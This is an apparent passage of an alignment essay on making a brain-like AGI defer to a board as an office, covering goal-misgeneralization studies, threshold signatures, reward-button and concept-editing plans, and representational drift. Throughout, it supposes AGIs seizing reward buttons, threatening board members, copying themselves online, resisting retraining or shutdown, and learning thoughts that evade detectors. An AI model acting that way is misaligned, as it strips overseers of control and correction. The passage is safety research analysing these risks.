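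Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the choice between Alice's face and her role. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 tests, choosing colour over shape. Nothing in its training favoured either feature, so the preference must have come from the way it learned.

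They also examined the two parts of the CoinRun agent, a critic that estimated how good each situation was and an actor that chose the moves. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. The actor had learned "move right" and the critic something like "reach the wall". If a brain-like AGI's actions could differ in this way from what its value predictors favored, inspecting its deference predictor would not be enough to show whom it would obey.

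An agent can also defer to the wrong guide. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a partner often showed it the right order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took the worst possible order, the agent followed that partner too, even though it could observe its own penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

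This agent accepted the new partner at once, but it mistakenly followed whoever was in the partner's position. If rotating officeholders trained an AGI out of its attachment to Alice, the AGI might make the same mistake and defer to an impostor in the chair's seat.

Shah and colleagues suggest training with more varied partners, but they warn that designers can't anticipate every feature that stays fixed during training and changes later. For the board, these might include a solvent company, a single undisputed charter and courts that are open. They also note that many of their examples were designed to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

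### How many exceptions are enough

Early results suggested that the remedy required only a small change to the training data. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Later work found that the necessary share varies. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was usually in one corner, the mouse kept heading for that corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of the training mazes. When the cheese was usually on a dish, placing it off the dish in 1 percent of the mazes was enough. A task with keys and chests needed about 10 percent.

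They also prove that training may not correct behaviour that goes wrong only in rare cases. Ordinary training selects for behaviour with a high average reward, and in practice it stops when that average is close to the maximum. Suppose obeying Alice differs from obeying the board in one interaction in a thousand. An AGI that always obeyed Alice would lose at most a thousandth of the maximum average reward, so training that tolerates a shortfall of that size could leave it obeying Alice.

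Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret, the gap between what an agent earned in a situation and the most it could have earned there. A second program keeps choosing the situations in which the agent's regret is greatest. If the agent ignores the cheese, the program gives it more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. In theory this prevents the failure even if such mazes are very rare at the start. In the board example, the AGI would do badly when Alice telephoned after her retirement, so the program would give it more of those calls.

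In the experiments, training on regret usually worked better than ordinary training. The strongest version, which could calculate the best score exactly, still worked when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But on the task with keys and chests, a version that had to estimate the best score did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs a reliable reward in the unusual cases. Trainers could supply one for Alice's telephone calls but would have trouble doing so for a disputed election in which nobody yet knew who was chair.

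*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned to pursue one object, or first one object and then another, and then chose between pairs of objects in new settings. A model with only a few parameters fitted their choices well. If such models also worked for far more complex systems, designers could estimate in advance whether an AGI trained to defer first to Alice and then to the board would still favour Alice.

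*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in a grid where it sometimes needed a key to reach its goal. The agent handled those tasks well. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless, the key still influenced the agent's behaviour. They suspect that the model had learned from games to connect keys with progress, and that its instructions did not fully suppress the association. An AGI that followed the charter in nearly every case might similarly keep giving some weight to Alice's wishes after she had lost all authority.

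The closest experiment to the problem of separating an office from its holder concerns the roles in a language model's input. The operator who sets up a chatbot gives it instructions, and a user then gives it text that it should sometimes treat only as material to work on. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained models to keep the two apart, and test results improved. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the two roles, the models' answers hardly changed. The models had learned which kinds of task usually came from the operator, so they were responding to the content instead of its source.

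Wang and colleagues added swapped examples, which helped. They then found that the models also favoured whatever came nearest the start of the text. More examples reduced that problem too, but the researchers expected further shortcuts to appear and thought patching them one at a time was a poor strategy. They got better results by leaving a gap in the numbering of word positions between the operator's text and the user's, which strengthened the signal that separates the roles. A comparable signal for a board would have to mark its decisions as the board's own, whoever announced them.

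## Marking the office directly with keys, seals or labelled concepts

A digital signature could mark a decision as the board's own. The holder of a private key, a long secret number, can use it to compute a signature for a document. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. Programmers could store the board's public key in the Steering Subsystem, along with ordinary code that checks signatures. The check would work from the AGI's first day, before its world-model contained any boards, companies or people.

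Such a check would identify the office the way a face identifies a person. Alternatively, the programmers could wait until the AGI has learned what the board is, then find that concept in its world-model and attach value to it. In both cases the programmers pick out the office themselves, so the AGI doesn't have to infer it from a record of obeying Alice.

### Four signatures out of seven

If the board had a single private key, anyone who copied it could give the AGI orders. A threshold signature avoids this by dividing the key among *n* holders, so that any *k* of them can sign together but fewer than *k* cannot. For a seven-member board that decides by majority, *n* is 7 and *k* is 4.

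In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among several holders. Suppose the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Any two holders can work out the secret because two points determine a line, but one alone learns nothing about it because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To require four holders, the scheme uses a cubic curve, which takes four points to determine. In a threshold signature, the secret is a signing key, and the holders never reassemble it. Each uses their share to compute part of a signature, and four parts combine into one signature that fits the public key. This signature can look the same whichever four holders sign, so it need not contain anything that ties the AGI's deference to a particular holder.

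Suppose an attacker has a 0.05 chance each year of compromising any one share, whether by theft, bribery or threats. If the seven chances are independent, the probability that the attacker gets at least four shares is:

35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ + 21 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95 + 0.05⁷ ≈ 0.0002

That is about one chance in 5,000, compared with one in 20 for a single key. A higher threshold would make forgery even harder, but absences would be more likely to stop the board from signing. The last column below assumes that each member has a 0.1 probability of being unavailable when the board needs to sign.

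| Members who must sign | Attacker can sign | Board cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 0.30 | 0.0000001 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.000006 | 0.03 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.0000000008 | 0.52 |

If all seven had to sign, the board would be unable to order a shutdown more than half the time.

The low figure for 4 of 7 holds only if shares are compromised independently, which is unrealistic. The members answer to the same courts, probably use the same signing software and may face the same threats. Suppose that in one year out of 100, a government puts pressure on the whole board, and each member gives way with probability 0.5. A majority then gives way half the time. Even if other years are slightly safer, keeping the average risk to each share at 0.05, the chance of a compromised signature rises to about 0.005, more than 25 times the earlier figure. If all of the risk came from a software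 flaw that exposed all seven shares at once, the chance would be 0.05, the same as for an undivided key.

Threshold signatures handle succession fairly well. When Alice leaves the board, the other members can issue new shares of the same key, including one for her successor. The public key stays the same, so nobody has to alter the AGI's detector. Alice's old share won't combine with the new ones, but it will still combine with other old shares from the same set. If four members from Alice's time kept theirs, they could still sign as the board after they had all retired. Departing members should therefore destroy their shares, though it is hard to prove that somebody hasn't kept a copy. The board could change the key instead, but then somebody would have to update the detector, and whoever could do that could choose the AGI's overseer.

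### Wanting the signature instead of the board

A valid signature lets the Steering Subsystem recognise an order, but its code also has to detect whether the AGI carried the order out. A shutdown is easy to detect. For most orders, the board would have to judge the AGI's work and sign a verdict, which would trigger a reward.

Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) analyses a cruder version of this arrangement, in which programmers connect the reward function to a button on a wall. He thinks a brain-like AGI would come to want people to press the button, much as someone who has tried an addictive drug wants more of it. The AGI would first have to understand the world fairly well, then see the button being pressed and experience a few of the rewards. It would also have to lack other motives strong enough to compete. It would not need millions of repetitions, just as a person who has eaten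 one delicious restaurant meal can work out how to get another.

An AGI like this could do useful work. In Byrnes's example, somebody gives it $100,000 and promises to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion, after a year of checking for lawbreaking. He still calls the plan terrible, because once the AGI was capable enough, it would try to seize the button and stop anyone from turning it off.

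The plan is easy to install and dangerous for the same reason. Pressing the button is conspicuous and comes immediately before every reward, so the learning algorithm assigns credit to the press. The board's signature would be just as conspicuous, while its deliberations would mostly take place out of the AGI's sight. An AGI rewarded for signed verdicts would probably come to value signatures and treat the board as their source. It would do what the board asked for as long as that was the easiest way to get them. Cryptography would stop it from counterfeiting a signature, but not from threatening four members until they signed.

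The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more elaborate scheme in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Byrnes quotes. An AI would place final value on receiving secret number sequences, which its operators would release one at a time and destroy if it tried to seize them. The first would give it 99 percent of all the satisfaction it could ever have and the second 99 percent of what remained, so after two it would have little to gain from a long and risky plot. Bostrom worried that the AI might not trust people to keep releasing the sequences. Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to give an AI such a precise goal, though he thinks reward training could make the basic idea of cryptographic tokens work. He mentions dividing control of the tokens among several people, as a threshold signature does, but considers the result only marginally better than a button on a wall.

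Byrnes also considers hiding the button. People would pause the AGI after it sent an email, score the email, and deliver the reward before the AGI resumed. Sending a good email would then feel satisfying in itself, like swallowing food when hungry. The board could hide its signed verdicts in the same way, so that the credit went to whatever the AGI had been doing, whether that was deferring or only appearing to defer. Byrnes doesn't think hiding the button makes the plan good, since he still expects the AGI to want to get a copy of itself onto the internet. The board also could not hide its orders, because the AGI has to read them to obey them.

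Programmers could instead keep signatures out of the reward and use them only to correct the deference predictor. The AGI would then have less reason to collect signatures. But the predictor would learn which thoughts come before a valid signature. The easiest of these to learn is probably the thought of a signed document, so the AGI might end up deferring to signed documents rather than to the office.

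### The seal in the Thames

In December 1688, as William of Orange's army advanced on London, James II burned writs for a new parliament, fled the city by night and dropped the Great Seal into the Thames on his way. Officials used the seal to authenticate the Crown's most formal documents, including the writs that summoned Parliament, so James may have hoped that nobody could lawfully govern without it.

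The English managed without the seal. William summoned a Convention by letter. It met in January 1689, resolved that James had abdicated, offered the throne to William and Mary, and passed an act declaring itself a parliament. The new monarchs had a new seal. According to a well-known story, a fisherman found the old one in the river.

If an AGI had recognised the Crown only by the old seal, it would have had nobody to obey from the night James fled, except perhaps the fisherman who found the seal. If James had taken the seal to France, the AGI would have gone on obeying him there. Most of the political nation accepted William and Mary first, and then accepted their seal because it was theirs. A signature detector reverses that order by treating whoever has the token as the board. The company could set up a procedure for replacing lost keys, but then whoever could start that procedure would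 control the AGI.

### Attaching value to the concept

Byrnes proposed the other method in 2023, and called it a plan for "mediocre alignment" because he could not tell whether it would lead to a good future. He compares it to what happens when somebody's idol tells them that the moon is awesome. Thoughts about the moon become attractive, and the person may start collecting moon-themed cards or volunteer to be an astronaut. Programmers would produce a similar change by editing the AGI's learned valuations. Byrnes used the concept of human flourishing as his example. With the board as the target, the steps would be:

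1. Train the AGI, perhaps mostly on videos, until it knows what the board is. It must not yet be able or willing to resist its programmers.
2. Pause the training and record which parts of the world-model are active when somebody in a video mentions the board.
3. Study when else those parts are active and what they connect to, in case they represent the words "the board" or a person saying them.
4. Give those parts a very high valence, and perhaps reduce the valence of everything else to zero.
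5. Restart the AGI, and let habits that help it to serve the board acquire some value of their own.

Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, groups this plan with two similar ones in *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024). To explain their appeal, he imagines teaching an alien about kindness. If the teacher could only show examples, the alien might learn the idea of charity instead. If the teacher could read the alien's mind, they could wait until it was thinking about kindness and then signal "that!" Herd thinks a system learns much richer concepts from prediction than from reward, because a prediction error carries detailed information, while a reward is only a score. It should therefore be easier to select a goal from what the system already knows than to build one out of rewards. In *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, he describes a more active version of the second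 step, in which programmers evoke the concept in the AGI instead of waiting for it to come up.

But choosing the board as the concept would not make the AGI defer to it. In Byrnes's simplified picture, the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, so "I'll ask the board" would have a high valence, but so would "I'll protect the board from its critics". An AGI that loved the board might fight a lawful decision to dissolve it, just as someone who loved the moon would fight a villain who planned to blow it up.

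The programmers would need a concept more like "I am deferring to the board". Byrnes discusses a similar target, "I am being corrigible and helpful", and explains why such a concept is hard to find. The programmers would have to record what was active in the AGI while it was being sincerely helpful, but they could not tell from its behaviour whether it was sincere. They might instead look for the concept of somebody else deferring to a board, which would be active when the AGI watched a film about a loyal civil servant, and hope that the value attached to that concept carried over to the AGI's thoughts about itself. Byrnes's argument that "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" share a concept gives some reason to hope so.

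Herd suggests a target closer to deference, "make sure this team can shut you down for adjustments." In 2024 he thought language models understood this goal well enough, though he would not have trusted them with the goal of human flourishing. But "this team" could mean the board itself or the seven people now on it, so the programmers would still have to check which concept they had selected.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes compares three ways to label concepts of emotions. The AGI could have emotions of its own and learn to recognise the same ones in people, as he thinks humans do. Programmers could let it watch people, then use interpretability to find and label the concepts it formed. Or they could build that part of the world-model by hand. He leans towards interpretability, and the case for it is stronger when the concept is a board, because an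 AGI has no experience of being a board to match with what it sees. Programmers could write out the charter by hand, but Byrnes argues that most of the work is connecting concepts to everything else, and the AGI has to learn those connections.

A one-off edit may not be enough, so programmers might want a program that reads the AGI's thoughts continuously and rewards it whenever it is thinking about deferring. Many safety researchers oppose this kind of training. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Byrnes agrees about language models, but argues in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) that a brain-like AGI would be different because brains store beliefs and desires separately and update them differently. The reward changes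 what the AGI wants, while its concept of the board changes only when its predictions about the board are wrong. The training therefore doesn't directly make the concept harder to detect.

A week later he added a qualification. If the AGI thought of disobeying in a way that the detector missed, the reward could still reinforce that way of thinking. For example, it might learn to think of an order from the board as a technical fault to work around. It would still understand what the board was, but that understanding would no longer influence what it wanted.

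Byrnes has little confidence in concept editing. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he writes that the plan conflicts with an AGI's continuous learning, which could make the label inaccurate, and that he is unnerved by a motivation system unlike that of any agent that has ever existed.

### How well researchers can find concepts

Nobody can try this on a brain-like AGI, but researchers have spent years looking for concepts inside language models. They usually look for a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, that corresponds to the concept. If they find one, they can detect the concept by measuring how far the activations point in that direction, and steer the model by pushing the activations along it.

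Some results are encouraging. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) reports that one or a few directions are enough to detect complex concepts, and that this always worked better than asking the model directly. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes a vector for the relation "antonym", extracted from English examples. When the researchers used it to steer a model working in Spanish, the model produced Spanish antonyms. Like an office, this relation has no face to recognize, but a system that learns from text can still represent such an abstract relation separately from the language in which it appears.

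Other results suggest that a search for the board could easily go wrong. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until the researchers changed which words and layers they took the vectors from. So programmers who failed to find the board might wrongly conclude that the AGI had no such concept. They might also wrongly conclude that it had one. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examined 24 concepts in matched pairs, including Paris and Tokyo, and Freedom and Justice. By one measure, the effect of steering seemed to change with model size, but the trend disappeared under more careful measurement.

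Even if the AGI has a real concept of the board, a label may not fit that concept in every context. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), a concept's representation changes with its context, while the relations among its versions stay consistent. The AGI might then represent the board in a shutdown order differently from the board in a pension report, and a label that fitted one might miss the other. *MAxBench* (2026), which compares ten methods of finding concepts, starts from the concern that complex concepts may need a richer representation than a single direction.

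These methods also begin with examples. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses a benchmark with 144 examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without. If Alice appeared in every example of the board, the resulting direction could represent Alice rather than the board, so the programmers would need the same unusual cases as in training. Unlike in training, though, they could show the AGI these cases as text or film without it having to act on them.

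How much of this carries over to a brain-like AGI depends on whether the programmers need to detect a concept or steer with it. The 2025 monitoring paper found that the best direction for detecting a concept can be very different from the best one for steering. That would be a serious problem for anyone trying to steer a language model towards deference, but it matters less for Byrnes's plan, in which programmers need to detect the concept reliably so that value can attach to whatever is active. However, a language model's activations are numbers in a known arrangement, whereas nobody knows how a brain-like world-model would store its concepts. Steering also changes what a language model writes, which is weak evidence about what a different kind of system would want.

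### Whether an office is a natural abstraction

Programmers can label the board only if the AGI has a concept that matches it. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has a theory about which concepts a learning system will form. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, he says abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world, not of the mind that studies it. Roughly, a good abstraction of something keeps the information that matters far away from it and drops the rest. If the world has such structure, very different learners should form many of the same concepts, and Wentworth hopes to show that their internal organisation will reflect that structure.

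By this standard, an office seems fairly natural. A supplier who wants to know whether the company will pay her next year needs to know what the board has decided and what powers it has. She can ignore its members' moods and even their names, and most of what she knows will still be useful after all seven have left. An AGI that learned to predict human affairs would have good reason to form the same concept.

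However, the most useful concept for prediction may be "whoever has effective control". Ordinarily that is the board, so the AGI could use one concept for both. If a group of managers took over the company's bank account and ignored the board, the supplier would make better predictions by watching the managers. An AGI's concept of "the board" might similarly shift to whoever holds power. The charter's details are not natural concepts either, since no learner would work out that a quorum is five without reading the charter or watching many meetings.

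Wentworth also gives a reason not to look for a concept of the board as one large person. He found a result showing that an ideal financial market need not behave like a single agent with stable preferences, even though nobody can make money by exploiting its inconsistencies. For example, a market's willingness to swap Apple shares for Google shares can depend on which traders grew rich earlier. A board's decisions can similarly depend on the order in which its members vote, so the programmers' concept of the board would have to include its voting procedure.

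### Two methods on the hard cases

The two methods tend to fail in different situations.

| Case | Signature detector | Labelled concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ben succeeds Alice | Works without any change | Works if the label picked out the board and not Alice |
| Alice telephones after she retires | Ignores her, since she cannot sign alone | May respond to her if she appeared in too many of the examples |
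| The chair is vacant | Any four of the remaining members can sign | Works if the AGI understands that a seat can be empty |
| Three members meet without a quorum | Ignores them, but would accept four who signed without meeting | Can take the missing members into account |
| Two groups claim to be the board | Accepts whichever has four shares | Can represent the dispute, but may favour the stronger group |
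| A thief gets four shares | Obeys the thief | May notice that the order is out of character |
| The board loses its keys | Obeys nobody until somebody changes the code | Still recognises the board |

A signature detector is more reliable than a labelled concept on routine questions of succession, where it applies an exact rule that nobody has to teach the AGI. It does worst when the board loses sole control of its token, and in those cases a labelled concept could draw on everything the AGI knows about the company. But programmers can test the detector before they switch the AGI on, while they might not find out that they labelled the wrong concept until the AGI disobeys.

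The programmers could require an order both to have a valid signature and to activate the AGI's concept of a decision by the board. If only one condition were met, the AGI would do nothing new and ask for confirmation. That would be sensible for a suspicious order to expand its powers but dangerous for a shutdown order, because an AGI that wanted to keep running could always find something suspicious about the order. The programmers could therefore have the AGI accept any signed shutdown order without further checks. A thief with four key shares could then shut the AGI down but could not make it follow other orders.

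## How the concept of the office can drift

Suppose the programmers attached the deference drive to the right concept, and the AGI accepted Ben's first instruction as readily as it had accepted Alice's. The AGI may then run for decades, and it will keep learning while the board's members, rules and circumstances keep changing. Drift is any change after which the drive no longer responds to the office the programmers meant. It can start in four places.

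| What changes | Example | What may still look normal |
|---|---|---|
| The encoding: the pattern of activity that stands for the board | The deference predictor goes on looking for last year's pattern | The AGI can explain the charter perfectly |
| The meaning: what the AGI counts as a decision of the board | Members start sending software agents to vote for them | The AGI defers to decisions of the older kind |
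| The concept's standing: whether the AGI thinks there is anything to defer to | The AGI concludes that a board is only seven people following a convention | The AGI predicts the board's votes better than ever |
| The institution: the board itself | A series of lawful amendments leaves two members in control | The AGI follows every valid decision |

### The pattern moves and the meaning stays

The neurons that respond to a smell may change from one month to the next. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021) recorded for weeks at a time from single neurons in the piriform cortex of mice, where activity is thought to determine an odour's identity. At any moment the neurons' activity was enough to tell one odour from another, but the pattern for each odour gradually changed.

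To measure the change, Schoonover and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results, on the first day's recordings. After 32 days it did little better than chance.

In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) note that the neural activity representing a mouse's position and movement also changes over days and weeks as the mouse repeats a learned task, with no obvious change in its behavior. Whatever reads this activity must therefore adjust as it changes.

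A Thought Assessor also reads patterns in the world-model, so one that had stopped learning would have the same problem as the classifier. Suppose each week's pattern for "the board" has a correlation of 0.98 with the previous week's, and the changes are in random directions. After *n* weeks, the correlation with the original pattern is 0.98 to the power *n*, which is 0.92 after four weeks, 0.35 after a year and 0.04 after three years. If the programmers froze a predictor at the start of Alice's term, it would hardly respond to the board by the end of it. The figure of 0.98 is invented, and the mouse data suggest that drift can be much faster.

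Questioning the AGI would not reveal the problem. It would still know about the board, because the parts of its world-model that use the concept would have adjusted to each small change. Only the deference predictor would have stopped tracking the concept.

Drift might also favour Alice over the board. Schoonover and colleagues found that a smell's pattern drifted more slowly when the mouse encountered the smell every day. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) calls this result remarkable because the odour's chemical nature made little difference. If patterns for concepts drift in the same way, an AGI that hears from Alice daily and from the full board four times a year would keep a steadier pattern for Alice. A frozen predictor that initially responded to both would end up responding mostly to her.

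That is a large extrapolation, since results vary even within the senses. In one region of the mouse visual cortex, responses to drifting stripes were stable for weeks, while responses to natural films changed considerably. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses to smells over months in a region that sends signals to the piriform cortex. In people, *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* found that a program trained to recognise tastes from insula activity did worse on a different day (p = 0.044), with no significant drop for smells. None of these studies measured anything as abstract as an office.

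A computer's connections don't decay and regrow as a brain's do, but a brain-like AGI would probably still drift because it would learn continually. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist who works on drift, has emphasised that it may arise from continual learning, according to the University of Cambridge's *Study proposes how changes in the neural code unlock brain's 'inner learning'*.

Neuroscience offers some hope of a remedy. Rule, Loback and colleagues found that the drift in their mice was far from random, which made it easier for a simple weighted sum to keep extracting the same information. But part of the drift made any fixed set of weights less accurate over time, so the weights would need regular adjustment.

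Rule and O'Leary (2022), in *Self-healing codes*, modelled how a brain might make the adjustment. In their preprint, *Self-Healing Neural Codes* (2021), they asked whether a readout could track drift without an outside error signal. They built on Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. On any one day, most of the old pattern is still present, so the readout still responds. It can then strengthen its connections to neurons that have newly joined the pattern, which lets it keep recognising the pattern as more of the old neurons drop out.

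For a deference predictor, this would mean tracking changes in the concept of the board even in months when the board decided nothing. In the example above, if the predictor adjusted every week, the correlation between adjustments would never fall below 0.98. However, the method works only if the pattern changes little between adjustments. If the AGI read all of company law in an afternoon and reorganised what it knew, too little of the old pattern might survive for the predictor to recognise.

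A predictor that trains itself also preserves its mistakes. If five sixths of its response is to Alice's face, it will track her face. Byrnes has considered a similar rule for a gosling, where a predictor more than 95 percent confident that it was seeing the gosling's mother would train itself to be certain. He thought the rule might keep the predictor pointed at the real mother, or might gradually lead it to respond to patterns in noise.

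Programmers could also find the concept again by its relations to other concepts. Roth and Merriam (2023), in *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, analysed brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. The responses drifted cumulatively over many months, but the size of the differences between responses to different images did not change. If an AGI's concepts behaved that way, programmers could look for the concept that now had the board's old relations to the charter, the members and the company. They would have to repeat the search for as long as the AGI ran.

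The best remedy is probably to correct the predictor regularly against the board's real decisions and have it correct itself in between. Each verified decision would provide new ground truth, and frequent decisions might also slow the drift. But this requires the programmers to keep the predictor learning indefinitely, which exposes it to a different kind of drift.

### The meaning changes as the AGI learns

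An AGI must keep learning about the world to be useful. But because a brain-like AGI would update its beliefs and its desires separately, its programmers could slow down or stop the learning that changes its desires. Byrnes weighs the dangers of stopping this learning and of letting it continue in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025).

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a "visceral reaction updating dilemma", in which it is unsafe for programmers either to keep updating the AGI's reactions from labelled examples or to stop. If they keep updating, the world will eventually change so that the labels no longer match what the programmers intended. If they stop, the AGI's understanding will change until the old labels no longer mean what they did.

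Suppose the ground-truth signal for a board decision is a signature by four members. For years, four signatures have meant that several people met, argued and decided. Then the members acquire software agents that can sign for them, and soon the agents vote among themselves in under a second.

If the predictor is still learning, it learns that whatever precedes four signatures deserves deference, including a plan to send the agents a document that reliably gets them to sign. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. The AGI's desires come to fit the reward function so closely that they also fit its errors, which leads to specification gaming. In his example, an AGI rewarded for positive feedback gets it by kidnapping people's families. He compares the learning process to a river flowing to the sea, because it keeps pushing towards such exploits wherever programmers try to block it.

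If the predictor stopped learning before the agents arrived, it has no settled response to them. Byrnes describes a concept as a "fuzzy bundle of associations", and the agents' votes fit only some of the associations in the concept of the office. The votes come from the right seats and satisfy the charter, but nobody has deliberated. Byrnes calls the problem of applying an old concept to a new situation "concept extrapolation" and considers it the major danger of under-sculpting.

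A person who was unsure about the agents would reach a view by consulting their own sense of what was fair, but what the AGI would do depends on its code. Byrnes suggests that it might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with better ones, which would start with neutral valence, so the AGI would understand the new arrangements but be indifferent to them.

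He warns that people are likely to underestimate this danger. When people ask whether something counts as human flourishing, they are partly asking whether it is good, so they use all their moral judgement to answer, and the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. An AGI with a positive label on the same concept would not have that judgement. "Legitimate" is a similar word. A lawyer who asks whether the agents' vote is a legitimate decision of the board is partly asking whether people ought to follow it. An AGI without her judgement might extend the word in ways she would find absurd.

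Once learning stops, the result also depends on what the AGI happened to learn first. The AGI might even stop the learning deliberately. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. Similarly, an AGI still attached to Alice could predict that practice sessions under Ben would weaken the attachment, and make excuses to avoid them. Byrnes expects AGIs to resist changes to their desires by default, since an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to bring it about. But he doesn't think this is inevitable, because people often welcome such changes and describe themselves as older and wiser.

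A goal can also shift without new technology or a false belief. Byrnes once imagined an AI that always does what its supervisor wants and tends to adopt her attitudes. It reads a psychology textbook, realises how much she loves her best friend, and begins to care about the friend too. It then decides to obey the supervisor unless she tries to hurt the friend. An AGI that deferred to the board could similarly learn how much its members cared about the patients who use the company's medicines, and make a private exception for any decision that might harm them. The exception might not matter for years, and no test of ordinary obedience would reveal it.

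Another researcher replied that any goal could drift in this way, and that agents should get better at keeping their goals stable as they become more intelligent. Byrnes agreed that the problem was general but was not convinced that intelligence would solve it in time, because an AGI might become capable enough to be dangerous before it learned to keep its goals stable.

He describes a related dilemma about values. An AGI with no values locked in is hard to predict, while one with its present values locked in can't improve and may break down when the world changes. If designers locked in deference to a particular board under its current charter, the AGI would resist a sensible reform. If they left the definition of the office open, they couldn't predict what the AGI would accept as a reform.

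Byrnes finds both sides of each dilemma intuitively unacceptable, but points out that people would face the same dilemmas in a world without AGI. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to keep updating and leave values open, as human societies already do.

The most promising compromise is to update only in certain situations, as he thinks human compassion does. He imagines an all-powerful being who offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he lets it vaporise a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would find out, but he would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant. He thinks people learn compassion only when others are physically present, so they don't gradually learn to betray absent friends whenever they would benefit.

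A deference predictor could follow the same rule and learn only from episodes the trainers had checked. These would include real board meetings and phone calls from a retired Alice, since the AGI needs examples of orders that carry no authority. During months of unsupervised work, the predictor would still influence the AGI, but the AGI could not learn from times when ignoring the board had turned out well.

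Selective learning can also preserve an error. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander uses the term "trapped prior" for a belief or reaction that contrary experience fails to correct. If the idea of a spider produces alarm, thousands of encounters with harmless garden spiders may not remove it, because the alarm seems to confirm itself each time. An AGI that became attached to Alice might need something like the carefully designed exposure therapy used for phobias. The trainers would also still face a hard choice with the software agents, because they must decide which episodes count as real meetings.

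### The concept seems to dissolve

An AGI that kept studying people and companies might come to think that "the board" was a loose term for seven people, some documents, and a widespread habit of treating certain votes as important. It might then become unsure what it had been deferring to.

Peter de Blanc named this kind of problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology, in his sense, is an agent's model of what the world contains and what states the world can be in, and the agent's goal may assign a value to each of those states. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the old goal assigns no values to the new states, and the agent can't plan until it resolves this crisis.

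His approach is to translate. Suppose *U* is the old goal, which gives a value to every state in the old model, and *f* is a rule that matches each state *s* in the new model to a state in the old one. The agent can then use a new goal:

new value of *s* = *U*(*f*(*s*))

The difficulty is choosing *f*. De Blanc looks for a translation that makes the two models behave as similarly as possible, so that an action leads to corresponding results in both. Suppose the AGI's old model contained the state "the board has ordered a shutdown", and its new one contains only people, their mental states and their documents. A good translation would map many arrangements of people and documents to that one old state, and the AGI would still defer to the board. But it might or might not map arrangements that the old model never distinguished, such as a vote by members who had all been deceived, to that state.

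Some crises are milder than others. Notes on technical alignment quotes a 2012 essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai, *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, on people who lose their faith in God. Dai doubts that this is much of a crisis, because a world of people and matter is much like a world of people, matter and gods in which the number of gods is zero. Switching to a description in terms of microscopic particles would be a far bigger change.

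By that standard, learning that a board is a convention should be a very mild change, because the people, the votes and the off switch all remain. On Searle's account, an institutional fact can depend on acceptance and still be objective, so the discovery wouldn't discredit the board. Most people who learn that money is a convention keep using it. The change would be harder on an AGI that had come to think of the board as one large person with feelings, which a drive modelled on human social instincts might encourage, because it would discover that no such person existed.

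Byrnes makes a more troubling argument about deference itself in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He says that people intuitively picture a decision as coming from a free will that has no causes of its own. If Bob lies to a colleague about what a button does and the colleague presses it, people say that Bob manipulated the colleague, because they trace the action back to Bob's will and stop there. Similarly, an AI seems corrigible (willing to accept correction) when important things happen because of its supervisor's will rather than its own.

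But every decision has causes, including a person's situation, biology and past conversations. Byrnes argues that the better one can model somebody, the less sense it makes to speak of leaving a decision to them. He compares the AGI to somebody balancing a pile of rocks, who doesn't think of letting the rocks express themselves. He expects capable AGIs to end up with concepts that match the world, and he doubts that manipulation, empowerment or corrigibility will be among them.

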